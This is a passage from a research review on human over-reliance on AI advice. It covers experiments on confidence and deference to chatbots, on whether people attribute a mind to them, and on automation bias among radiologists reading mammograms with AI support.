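The 2 points don't prove that people without AI judged each answer well. Like person A in the earlier example, their confidence might have been right on average even if they didn't know which answers were wrong. The paper gives no calibration curve or AUC for either group. A rating after "I don't know" is also ambiguous, since a participant could enter 0 for having no answer or 100 for being certain of not knowing.

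Asking about confidence may have changed how often people declined to answer. Without AI or stakes, participants declined 17% of questions in Study 2, compared with 32% in Study 3 and 35% in Study 4, neither of which asked about confidence. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged people to guess. People who are about to rate an answer may feel obliged to give one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies recruited separate groups of people, and the rate of declining also differed by 8 percentage points between Studies 1a and 1b, which both left out the confidence question. Still, Study 2, the only study with confidence data, was also the one in which people were least willing to say "I don't know".

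### An AI chosen to be wrong

One objection to these experiments is that someone who copies an AI's answer to an obscure film question may be acting sensibly. Participants did not know which model they were using, and nothing warned them that nearly all its answers were wrong. Newer models answered most of the six questions correctly, so a confidence of 76% might have been about right for the chatbots people use at home. On this view, the experiments make reasonable deference look like a fault because they used an unusually inaccurate model.

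Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the bad advice makes the result interpretable. If the AI had been reliable, participants might have given fewer "I don't know" answers because they were sensibly delegating to it. They argue that this can't explain the fall, because the AI was usually wrong.

This reply addresses how good the tool was, but whether deferring was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe about it. The experiments show that people answer more often and feel surer when a suggestion is available, even a worthless one, but not that they were careless. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, much of the fall would be harmless, because correct answers would replace those responses.

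A test is fairer when the AI is sometimes right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it argue for the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and for the tempting wrong answer on the others.

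In the first experiment, people without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they had little ability to tell good advice from bad. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, and it was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

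Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They infer it from people's answers, so a participant who examined a wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. They also say surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results support this. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with AI got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people working alone.

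In the third experiment, the researchers paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and were slightly more likely to accept its right ones. So they became better at judging the advice, rather than just following it less. The design does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Many jobs also provide neither so promptly.

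In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of information. One group worked alone. Another gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT and then gave a final answer. ChatGPT's mistakes were unscripted. It was right about two-thirds of the time, and the students who used it accepted 62% of its wrong recommendations.

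The three sets of results allow a comparison of overconfidence at different rates of AI error:

| Experiment | AI answers that were right | Rise in confidence with AI | Overconfidence without AI | Overconfidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2, no stakes | About 11% | 46 points | 2 points | 66 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | 12 points | 20 points | 26 points |
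| Ren | 66% | 8 points | 3 points | 4 points |

Confidence rose in all three experiments, but overconfidence rose sharply only where the AI was nearly always wrong. In Ren's study, the students' accuracy rose almost as much as their confidence. The tasks and participants also differed, and people who start at 30% confidence have more room to rise than people who start at 65%. Still, much of the 66 points comes from the researchers' choice of questions, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar figure among employees who use a system that is usually right.

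(Ren's results need some caution because the published figures don't all fit together. The reported accuracy and acceptance of wrong advice imply that final answers matched ChatGPT's in at least 80% of trials, but Ren gives the rate as 59%.)

A small average rise can hide large overconfidence after wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. Ratings averaged 82%, and participants were overconfident by about 8 points when the advice was right and about 45 points when it was wrong. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since an extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

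Fernandes and colleagues found low sensitivity in another study of AI use and self-assessment. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people who used AI were highly confident whether an answer was right or wrong. They scored higher than people without AI but overestimated their scores, and a monetary incentive did not correct this. Among people without AI, the least skilled overestimated themselves most, but among people with AI the bias was about the same at every skill level. If that pattern held at work, an employer could not identify overconfident users by testing their ability.

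### When AI advice lowers confidence

An experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026 found the opposite effect on confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes how Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate that they believed came from an AI, made a final prediction and rated their confidence again. The researchers had scripted the estimate so that it was always above or below the participant's own prediction.

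Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. A person can therefore keep their answer but become less sure of it, which a reliance score would miss. *Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers (Soleimanof and Neufeld, 2025), also reported that AI advice about another person could reduce confidence.

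Every group received advice, so some of the fall might have happened anyway when people reconsidered their prediction. In Ren's study, students who worked alone became slightly more confident between their first and final answers, which is some reason to doubt this explanation, though the task was very different. The larger fall among people who rejected the advice may also be partly a statistical effect, because their confidence ratings may have started higher and so had further to fall. Salvador reports that, among participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy, 14% of the more confident moved towards the advice, compared with 48% of the less confident.

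Several differences in design could explain why confidence rose in the film experiments and fell in this one. The film participants mostly lacked an answer, and the AI supplied one. The game participants had already committed to a prediction when the AI contradicted it. They were also judging a person they had just talked to, so they might reasonably think they knew something the AI did not. Finally, Marcoccia and colleagues compared separate groups of people, while Soleimanof and Neufeld compared the same people before and after advice.

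Asking for a first answer can't be the whole explanation, because Ren also asked for one and confidence rose by 9 points among students who then used ChatGPT. The difference may be that ChatGPT often agreed with the students, whereas the estimate in the game never matched the participant's prediction. Agreement should raise confidence and disagreement should lower it, so the average effect would depend on how often each occurs.

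Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants became more confident even though the AI contradicted their tentative beliefs. But they have no record of first answers, so they can't know how many participants held such a belief. A direct test would use one set of questions, ask only some participants for a first answer, and randomly vary whether the AI agrees with it. Until someone runs this test, the explanation based on agreement is plausible but unproven.

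The distinction matters at work because systems give advice at different times. A program that drafts an answer before the employee has thought about the case resembles the film experiments, and may produce unfounded confidence. One that comments on a decision the employee has already made resembles the money game, and could prompt a useful second look or make a competent person doubt a correct decision.

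### Confidence in ordinary work

No study appears to have recorded people's confidence after AI advice in their ordinary work and compared it with whether they were right. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, reviewed research on how systems communicate their uncertainty and called for more studies in practical settings. Shaw and Nave also recommend field experiments. They note that their own studies give only a snapshot from one set of puzzles, while people outside the laboratory often use AI repeatedly and may learn from its errors.

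Some workplace studies come close to measuring confidence after wrong advice. A 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their confidence and mental effort when using generative AI, but it had no correct answers to check that confidence against. Software developers have misjudged how AI affected their speed, but they were judging their own performance rather than whether a particular answer was right.

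Collecting the missing data would be simple in some jobs. Staff could rate their confidence when they complete a case, and someone could later compare the ratings with the outcomes. But giving a rating may change how people work. In the film experiments, it may have made them more willing to guess. Ren saw a more welcome effect after asking a third group of students to consider, before their final answer, their own reasons and what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation. They accepted 40% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62% in the group without the prompt, and their average confidence was 4 points lower. An employer could limit the effect of ratings on the work by requesting them for only a random sample of cases, and could look for any effect by comparing decisions on those cases with the rest.

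## Attributing a mind to a chatbot and taking its advice

People may accept a chatbot's wrong answers partly because they credit it with a mind. Until recently only people could hold a fluent conversation, so fluency used to be good evidence of understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that people may respond to a chatbot as though it understood them even when they know it is a computer program. Users reacted this way to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules, and today's systems are far more convincing. Whether that impression makes people accept more wrong answers is a separate question.

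### How researchers measure mind attribution

Researchers usually measure how much mind people attribute to a system by listing mental capacities and asking how far the system has each one. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) used 20 capacities, from planning and memory to guilt and relief. Participants rated ChatGPT on each from 1 to 100. They also answered a single question about consciousness, where 1 meant that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences".

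The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each person's twenty ratings to a few weighted totals, combining ratings that tended to rise and fall together. People who credited ChatGPT with happiness also tended to credit it with hope and passion, and these ratings formed a dimension called "experience". Memory, knowing and deciding belonged to another, called "intelligence". The two dimensions accounted for 64% of the variation in the ratings. On average, participants gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

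The two dimensions resemble agency and experience, which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2007. Colombatto and colleagues chose their 20 capacities to represent those dimensions, so finding them again isn't surprising. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, asked about a different list of 40 capacities, including bodily ones such as feeling tired, and found three groups, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. Having intentions fell into the emotional group, although it sounds more like agency. Results about "agency" in different studies may therefore concern different beliefs.

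People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people spent a month using an AI designed to seek a relationship with them. Their ratings of how conscious AI seemed rose by 11 percentage points, but their belief that it really was conscious rose by only 5.

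Attitudes may be changing as well. In July 2023, 33% of a US sample gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness. In the 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, 43% did. They suspect that the two samples differed, because other evidence suggests that using ChatGPT makes people attribute more to it. Chen and colleagues found a similar fall in another measure. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of cognitive capacities dropped from 5.6 to 5.2 out of 7, while emotional ratings hardly moved. AI systems improved over those nine months, so the ratings were evidently not tracking what the systems could do. (Chen and colleagues had also changed how they screened participants, which might explain some of the drop.)

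### Consciousness ratings, trust and behaviour

Colombatto and colleagues combined ratings of ChatGPT's mind with a two-step experiment. They recruited 500 US adults online and excluded 90, mostly for failing attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population, with advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. About half the participants rated ChatGPT's mind before this task, and the rest rated it afterwards.

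Participants were right 62.7% of the time before the advice and 63.1% after it, a difference that was not significant. The advice was right 62.5% of the time. It contradicted the participant's first answer in 39% of trials, and participants switched in 58.3% of those.

The paper does not separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones, but these averages allow an estimate. The participants and the advice were about equally accurate, so each must have been right in about half of the disagreements. For accuracy to rise by only 0.4 percentage points, participants must have followed right advice about 60% of the time and wrong advice about 57%, which means they could almost never tell the two apart. Anyone in this experiment who took more advice would therefore usually have accepted more wrong advice too.

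At the end, participants rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the country questions and in general. The correlations were as follows:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust on this task and advice-taking | 0.58 |
| Trust in general and advice-taking | 0.41 |
| Consciousness rating and trust in general | 0.25 |
| Consciousness rating and trust on this task | 0.11 |
| Consciousness rating and advice-taking | −0.10 |

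People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more, but they took its advice slightly less often. This negative correlation was weak, and a Bayesian analysis found no clear support for it. The analysis did find strong evidence against a positive correlation, since the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

This is the paper's most important result for measuring over-reliance. A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that people who see consciousness in ChatGPT rely on it more, but if anything they followed its advice less. Some people may give high ratings to everything, which would produce a positive correlation between their answers to any two questions but not between their answers and their decisions. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a human-like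 agent affected what people said about their trust more than what they did.

The trust questions were somewhat useful, since answers about this particular task correlated fairly closely with advice-taking (0.58). But participants answered after the task, when they could remember how often they had switched, so this is weaker evidence than a correlation with their later behavior would be.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Because a donation has no right answer, the study could measure the influence of advice but not over-reliance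 on it.

Ratings of intelligence were related to advice-taking differently from ratings of consciousness. In a regression that included both intelligence and experience, each extra point people gave ChatGPT for intelligence was associated with taking its advice 0.31 percentage points more often, and each extra point for experience with taking it 1.04 percentage points less often. These are regression coefficients, not correlations, so they can't be compared in size with the figures in the table. They are also hard to compare with each other, because the model let the effect of each rating depend on the other, and few people rated experience highly. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link with intelligence as strong and the link with experience as weak.

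### Why the correlations do not show a cause

The experiment can't show that believing in a chatbot's intelligence makes people over-rely on it, or that believing in its feelings protects them, because nobody assigned participants their beliefs. People who differ in what they believe about ChatGPT differ in other ways too.

In the study, participants who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice. If some other trait makes these people reluctant to change an answer, that trait could produce a negative correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking, even if believing that ChatGPT is conscious has no effect.

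Taking ChatGPT's advice could also affect how intelligent people think it is. Someone who has just changed 10 answers on its advice may rate it as intelligent to make sense of having done so. Average intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the task (58 and 60), which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Another problem is that the intelligence scale includes "knowing" and "memory". A person who thinks that ChatGPT knows a lot about countries has an ordinary reason to take its advice on them, as they would with an encyclopaedia. The strong link with intelligence may therefore reflect a judgment about accuracy more than a belief about a mind.

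### Experiments that change the cue

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to versions of a system that appear more or less human-like, then test whether people accept wrong advice more often from the more human-like versions. Few experiments do all of this.

Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and showed the others no video. In a first study with 470 people, the researchers then measured only beliefs. In a second, with 604 people, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Theta was wrong on half of the questions, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves.

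In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the advice. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which was wrong on four questions. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems like".

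In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how greetings affect reliance on AI. Fifty people played a trivia game with two AI agents that differed only in that one opened half of its replies with a line such as "I'm happy to help!" Players saw how certain the agent sounded but not its answer, and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up later.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote articles about AI so that some readers were told that nobody understands how language models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

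| Experiment | Change | Beliefs about AI | Reliance | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, second study | Companion video | Higher ratings of mental capacities | 74–77% agreement in all groups, no significant difference | About 80% overall, not reported by video |
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but" | No change in human-likeness | Agreement fell from 81% to 75% | Fell |
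| Zhou and colleagues | Friendly greeting | Warmth up 33%, competence 8%, human-likeness 5% | Up 1.7% | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording in articles | No substantial change in opinions | Not measured | Not measured |

Only Kim and colleagues report how the cue affected acceptance of wrong advice. Chen and colleagues recorded the answers needed to calculate this, but published the effect of the videos only for right and wrong advice combined.

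The companion video did change beliefs. In the first study, it raised cognitive ratings from about 4.5 to 5.0 out of 7 and emotional ratings from 1.6 to 2.1. The video described language models as potential social partners with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the phrasing of neutral articles. An explicit claim that AI has a mind may therefore be more persuasive than passing uses of words like "thinks" or "knows".

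The experiment found no effect on agreement, but it was too imprecise to detect a small one. Chen and colleagues also found that people who gave higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, while emotional ratings made no clear difference, much as Colombatto and colleagues had found. Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. The video raised the ratings by about half a point, so even if this link were entirely causal, agreement would have risen only from 75% to about 76.5%. The margins of error on the group averages were around 5 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected such a change. The result does suggest that a short message about AI is unlikely to have a large effect on reliance.

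The machine video had one effect on behaviour. Everyone agreed with Theta less often when its explanation contradicted itself, but agreement fell more among people who had watched this video, from 87% with consistent explanations to 57% with inconsistent ones. Half of the answers with inconsistent explanations were correct, however, so the larger drop shows greater caution and not necessarily better judgment.

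### Separating wording from beliefs about a mind

Changing an AI's wording can affect reliance without affecting whether people think the AI has a mind. Kim and colleagues' results are the clearest example. People who saw the search engine's answers without hedging accepted 67% of the wrong ones. People without AI gave the same wrong answers 35% of the time, so about half of these acceptances would probably have happened anyway. The group that saw first-person hedges accepted 56% of wrong answers that had no hedge and 48% of those that had one. Their acceptance of right answers fell only from 92% to 89%.

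Ratings of human-likeness were 3.0 out of 5 for the system that said "I" and admitted doubt, and 3.1 for the system that did not hedge, so a change in perceived human-likeness does not explain why people became more careful. The simpler explanation is that they took the hedge as information about whether the answer was right. Kim and colleagues found support for this in participants' comments, most of which attributed the doubt to the system's difficulty in answering that question.

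It is also unclear how much the word "I" contributed. Only the group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less than the group that saw no hedges. But within the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell from 85% on plain answers to 71% on hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group.

Zhou and colleagues' greetings show the same separation on a smaller scale. "I can assist you with that" made the agent seem 8% less human-like, yet players relied on it 1.7% more. When the researchers considered warmth, competence and human-likeness together, perceived competence was the main predictor of reliance. A greeting contains no evidence of competence, so relying more on the agent because of one is a mistake of sorts, even if the effect is small. But it is a mistake about the system's capability, and a player could make it without attributing a mind to the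 system.

### Are users fooled or discerning?

Many researchers worry that human-like language leads people to over-rely on AI. Freire and colleagues describe the impression that a chatbot has a mind as a possible cognitive illusion, which could lead users to treat it like a friend or a trusted expert. Some earlier research supports this concern. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affected how well it drove. People were also slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make a mistake. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites a study in which a conversational interface for explaining an AI's decisions increased both trust and over-reliance, but adds that nobody knows how human-likeness leads to overtrust.

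Most of this evidence concerns trust, and the evidence on behaviour often has more than one explanation. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted far more wrong advice when it came in a conversation than when it came in a single line. The conversation was more human-like, but it also contained arguments for the wrong answer. People can give in to a fluent argument, as in the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave describe, whatever they believe about the chatbot's mind.

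The opposing view is that users are more discerning than this worry assumes. Colombatto and colleagues argue that people have sophisticated intuitions about what language models can do. Their participants mostly denied that ChatGPT had feelings, and the few who credited it with feelings were no more willing than the others to take its advice about populations. Participants in the other experiments sensibly paid attention to hedges and contradictions.

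These intuitions did little to help people catch errors. Colombatto and colleagues' participants distinguished between intelligence and feeling but followed right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate. Chen and colleagues' participants noticed contradictions, yet they agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, probably because the wrong answers matched what many of them already believed. Both experiments used questions that people could not easily answer alone, which made mistakes hard to spot. People who can tell what kind of thing a chatbot is may therefore still be poor at judging whether a particular answer is true.

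The results could differ in other contexts. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a chatbot's feelings may matter more when people seek advice on relationships or mental health. Chen and colleagues excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week, which would rule out many people who use them at work.

### The "AI employee" experiment

Companies have begun to present AI to their staff as a colleague. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions that contained planted errors. All the managers received the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, some that an "AI employee"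 called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

The label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes among all 813 managers in the analysis, but it did among those whose organisation charts already included AI agents. In that group, managers who believed they were checking an AI employee's work scored 16% lower on a measure combining how many errors they caught with how many of their flags were correct. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They were more likely to request a further review, so a second reader might have caught some of the errors they missed.

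This subgroup was small, with only about 60 managers per label if it made up 23% of participants. These organisations also differ from others in size and industry, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither factor reproduced the pattern. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article based on the same research, puts the fall in errors found at 18%, and its published summary does not mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup.

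The experiment used real managers and familiar kinds of document, but the task was simulated, and the main outcomes did not include beliefs about the AI's mind. The human label tests the role of those beliefs indirectly. If managers checked the AI employee's work less carefully because they thought a mind had produced it, they should have checked a human's work less carefully too, but they did not. The results fit better with a shift in responsibility, in which managers may have felt that an AI employee was responsible for its own mistakes, whether or not they believed it had a mind.

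None of the experiments by Colombatto, Chen, Kim, Zhou or Wiles and their colleagues compares people's beliefs about a system's mind with the quality of the decisions they make in their actual jobs. An employer could start by adding a few questions to a document review about whether reviewers think the system has a mind, and asking them beforehand so that the answers could not simply reflect how the review went.

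## Mammography: reader studies and screening programmes

Breast screening offers the closest comparison between over-reliance in the laboratory and results at work. In both settings, radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. Biopsies and later screening rounds show which decisions were right. Some large screening programmes have used AI, so researchers can compare the programmes' results with those of reader studies, in which radiologists read a prepared set of images with confirmed diagnoses.

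Both kinds of research measure sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom they do not recall. A radiologist who recalls women on weaker suspicion will usually find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, so a change in one measure is hard to interpret without the other.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. It was right on the ten training mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but wrong on 12 of the next 40.

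| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but accuracy still fell a lot among the most experienced radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that this group averaged more than 15 years in practice, and that Dratsch was surprised the AI affected even them. The experiment can't show how many of the errors the AI caused, because the radiologists never rated a mammogram without an AI suggestion. A wrong BI-RADS rating is often less serious than a missed cancer.

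Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied missed cancers directly in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI system that scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100. It marked any area that scored 10 or more. Forty of the women had cancer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

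| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false alarms | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

With AI, the median reader missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed. This is the rate of acceptance given error for missed cancers, the most dangerous kind of mistake. But readers working alone missed 29% of the same cancers, so the AI accounts for only about half of the 61%.

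Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less in these cancer cases, making 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. A change this small probably doesn't explain the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The results for false alarms are harder to explain, because readers recalled fewer healthy women, whereas following the AI would have led them to recall more. The AI's marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's scan on which the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled her when working alone, but only two did with the AI.

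Alternatively, readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI found would help separate the two explanations, because general reluctance should lower it and attention to the AI's marks should raise it.

In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas it had focused on. Without telling them, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In half of the altered readings, the radiologist saw the AI's rating before making a decision, and in the other half, afterwards.

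| When the altered rating appeared | Followed, AI only | Followed, AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36% | 18% |
| After the radiologist's decision | 34% | 17% |

Answering before seeing the AI's rating made almost no difference to the radiologists here. This is some evidence that two-step experiments don't understate over-reliance, at least for this task. The heatmaps appeared to halve the errors, but they were always shown in the last session, after the radiologists had read the same scans twice. The two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered ratings that appeared first, compared with 30% for the two most experienced.

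In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made wrong advice common. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a Dutch eye-tracking study that did not single out the AI's errors, and there AI support looked better. Twelve radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and looked longer at the areas that contained it.

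Radiologists also defer to each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed opinions from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias in screening may therefore be ordinary deference to a first opinion.

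### The laboratory effect

Radiologists read scans differently in a test than in the clinic, and researchers call this the laboratory effect. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, gave nine experienced radiologists mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had made better decisions in the clinic and had differed less from one another there.

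Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found closer agreement between test and clinical decisions. They gave each of ten expert readers in Australia about 200 examinations that the same reader had reported in the clinic up to five years earlier. Agreement was between 0.69 and 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 for another five readers who read one set twice under identical conditions, so the test setting added little disagreement. If anything, readers found more cancers in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues had found. Soh and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in Gur's study did better in the clinic because they had computer assistance there but not in the laboratory.

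The group that read one set twice had a median sensitivity of 70% both times. Seeing the same scans again is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 71% to 39% in the study by Taib and colleagues, where readers always worked without AI first.

The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how large the laboratory effect can be. It used 758 examinations from routine screening, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. It compared the original screening decisions with those of three radiologists who read the scans for the study, first without AI and then with Lunit's AI. As in Swedish screening, two radiologists read each scan separately and then discussed any that either had flagged.

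| Readings of the same 758 examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists found many more cancers than the original ones but would have recalled a third of the healthy women, a rate no screening programme could sustain. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the scans showed cancer and lowered their threshold for recall. However, they were also different people from the original radiologists and had no earlier scans or reports of symptoms to consult.

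AI moved these radiologists back towards normal screening behaviour. The system alone would have flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women, and with its advice the radiologists' own rates moved closer to both figures. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed. They therefore found 23 fewer cancers with AI than without it in the laboratory, but 52 more than the original screening had. Whether the AI appears to do harm depends on which of these two readings it is compared with.

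### How the share of cancers affects readers

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancer cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. Test sets contain a much higher proportion of cancer cases because researchers need enough of them to measure sensitivity. Two-thirds of the women in the set used by Taib and colleagues had cancer, as did half of those in the Milan and Swedish studies.

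People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans as one set, in which half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the normal workflow than in the later session.

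People miss rare targets partly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task to make targets seem more common. Participants found more of the targets, but false alarms almost tripled in one experiment.

Even without AI, a stricter threshold for recall can lower sensitivity almost as much as Taib and colleagues reported. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five experienced radiologists read 200 cases, 20 of them cancers. With no limit on recalls, the median radiologist recalled 25% of the women. When the researchers limited recalls to 10%, median sensitivity fell from 80% to 55% and specificity rose from 81% to 95%. The radiologists may have recalled so many at first partly because they knew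 that no real patient would face unnecessary tests.

This makes it difficult to apply the fall from 71% to 39% to a screening programme. Radiologists who read real scans with a stricter threshold might find fewer than 71% of those cancers even without AI, so their sensitivity would have less room to fall. But a negative AI result would confirm what they already expect, which could make them quicker to move on to the next scan.

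### Do test scores identify weak readers?

A test could give a wrong estimate of radiologists' average performance and still identify which radiologists miss the most cancers. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, checked this with 83 American radiologists. Each read a test set of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them read another set two years later. The researchers compared each person's results with their record in the clinic.

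The correlation between test and clinical sensitivity was 0.46 for sets with 15 hard-to-find cancers and close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. A test therefore predicted clinical performance better when its cancers were rarer and harder to find, as in real screening, but still too weakly to judge individual radiologists. Chance limits such comparisons, since the radiologists had read an average of only 26 scans with cancer in the three years before their first test.

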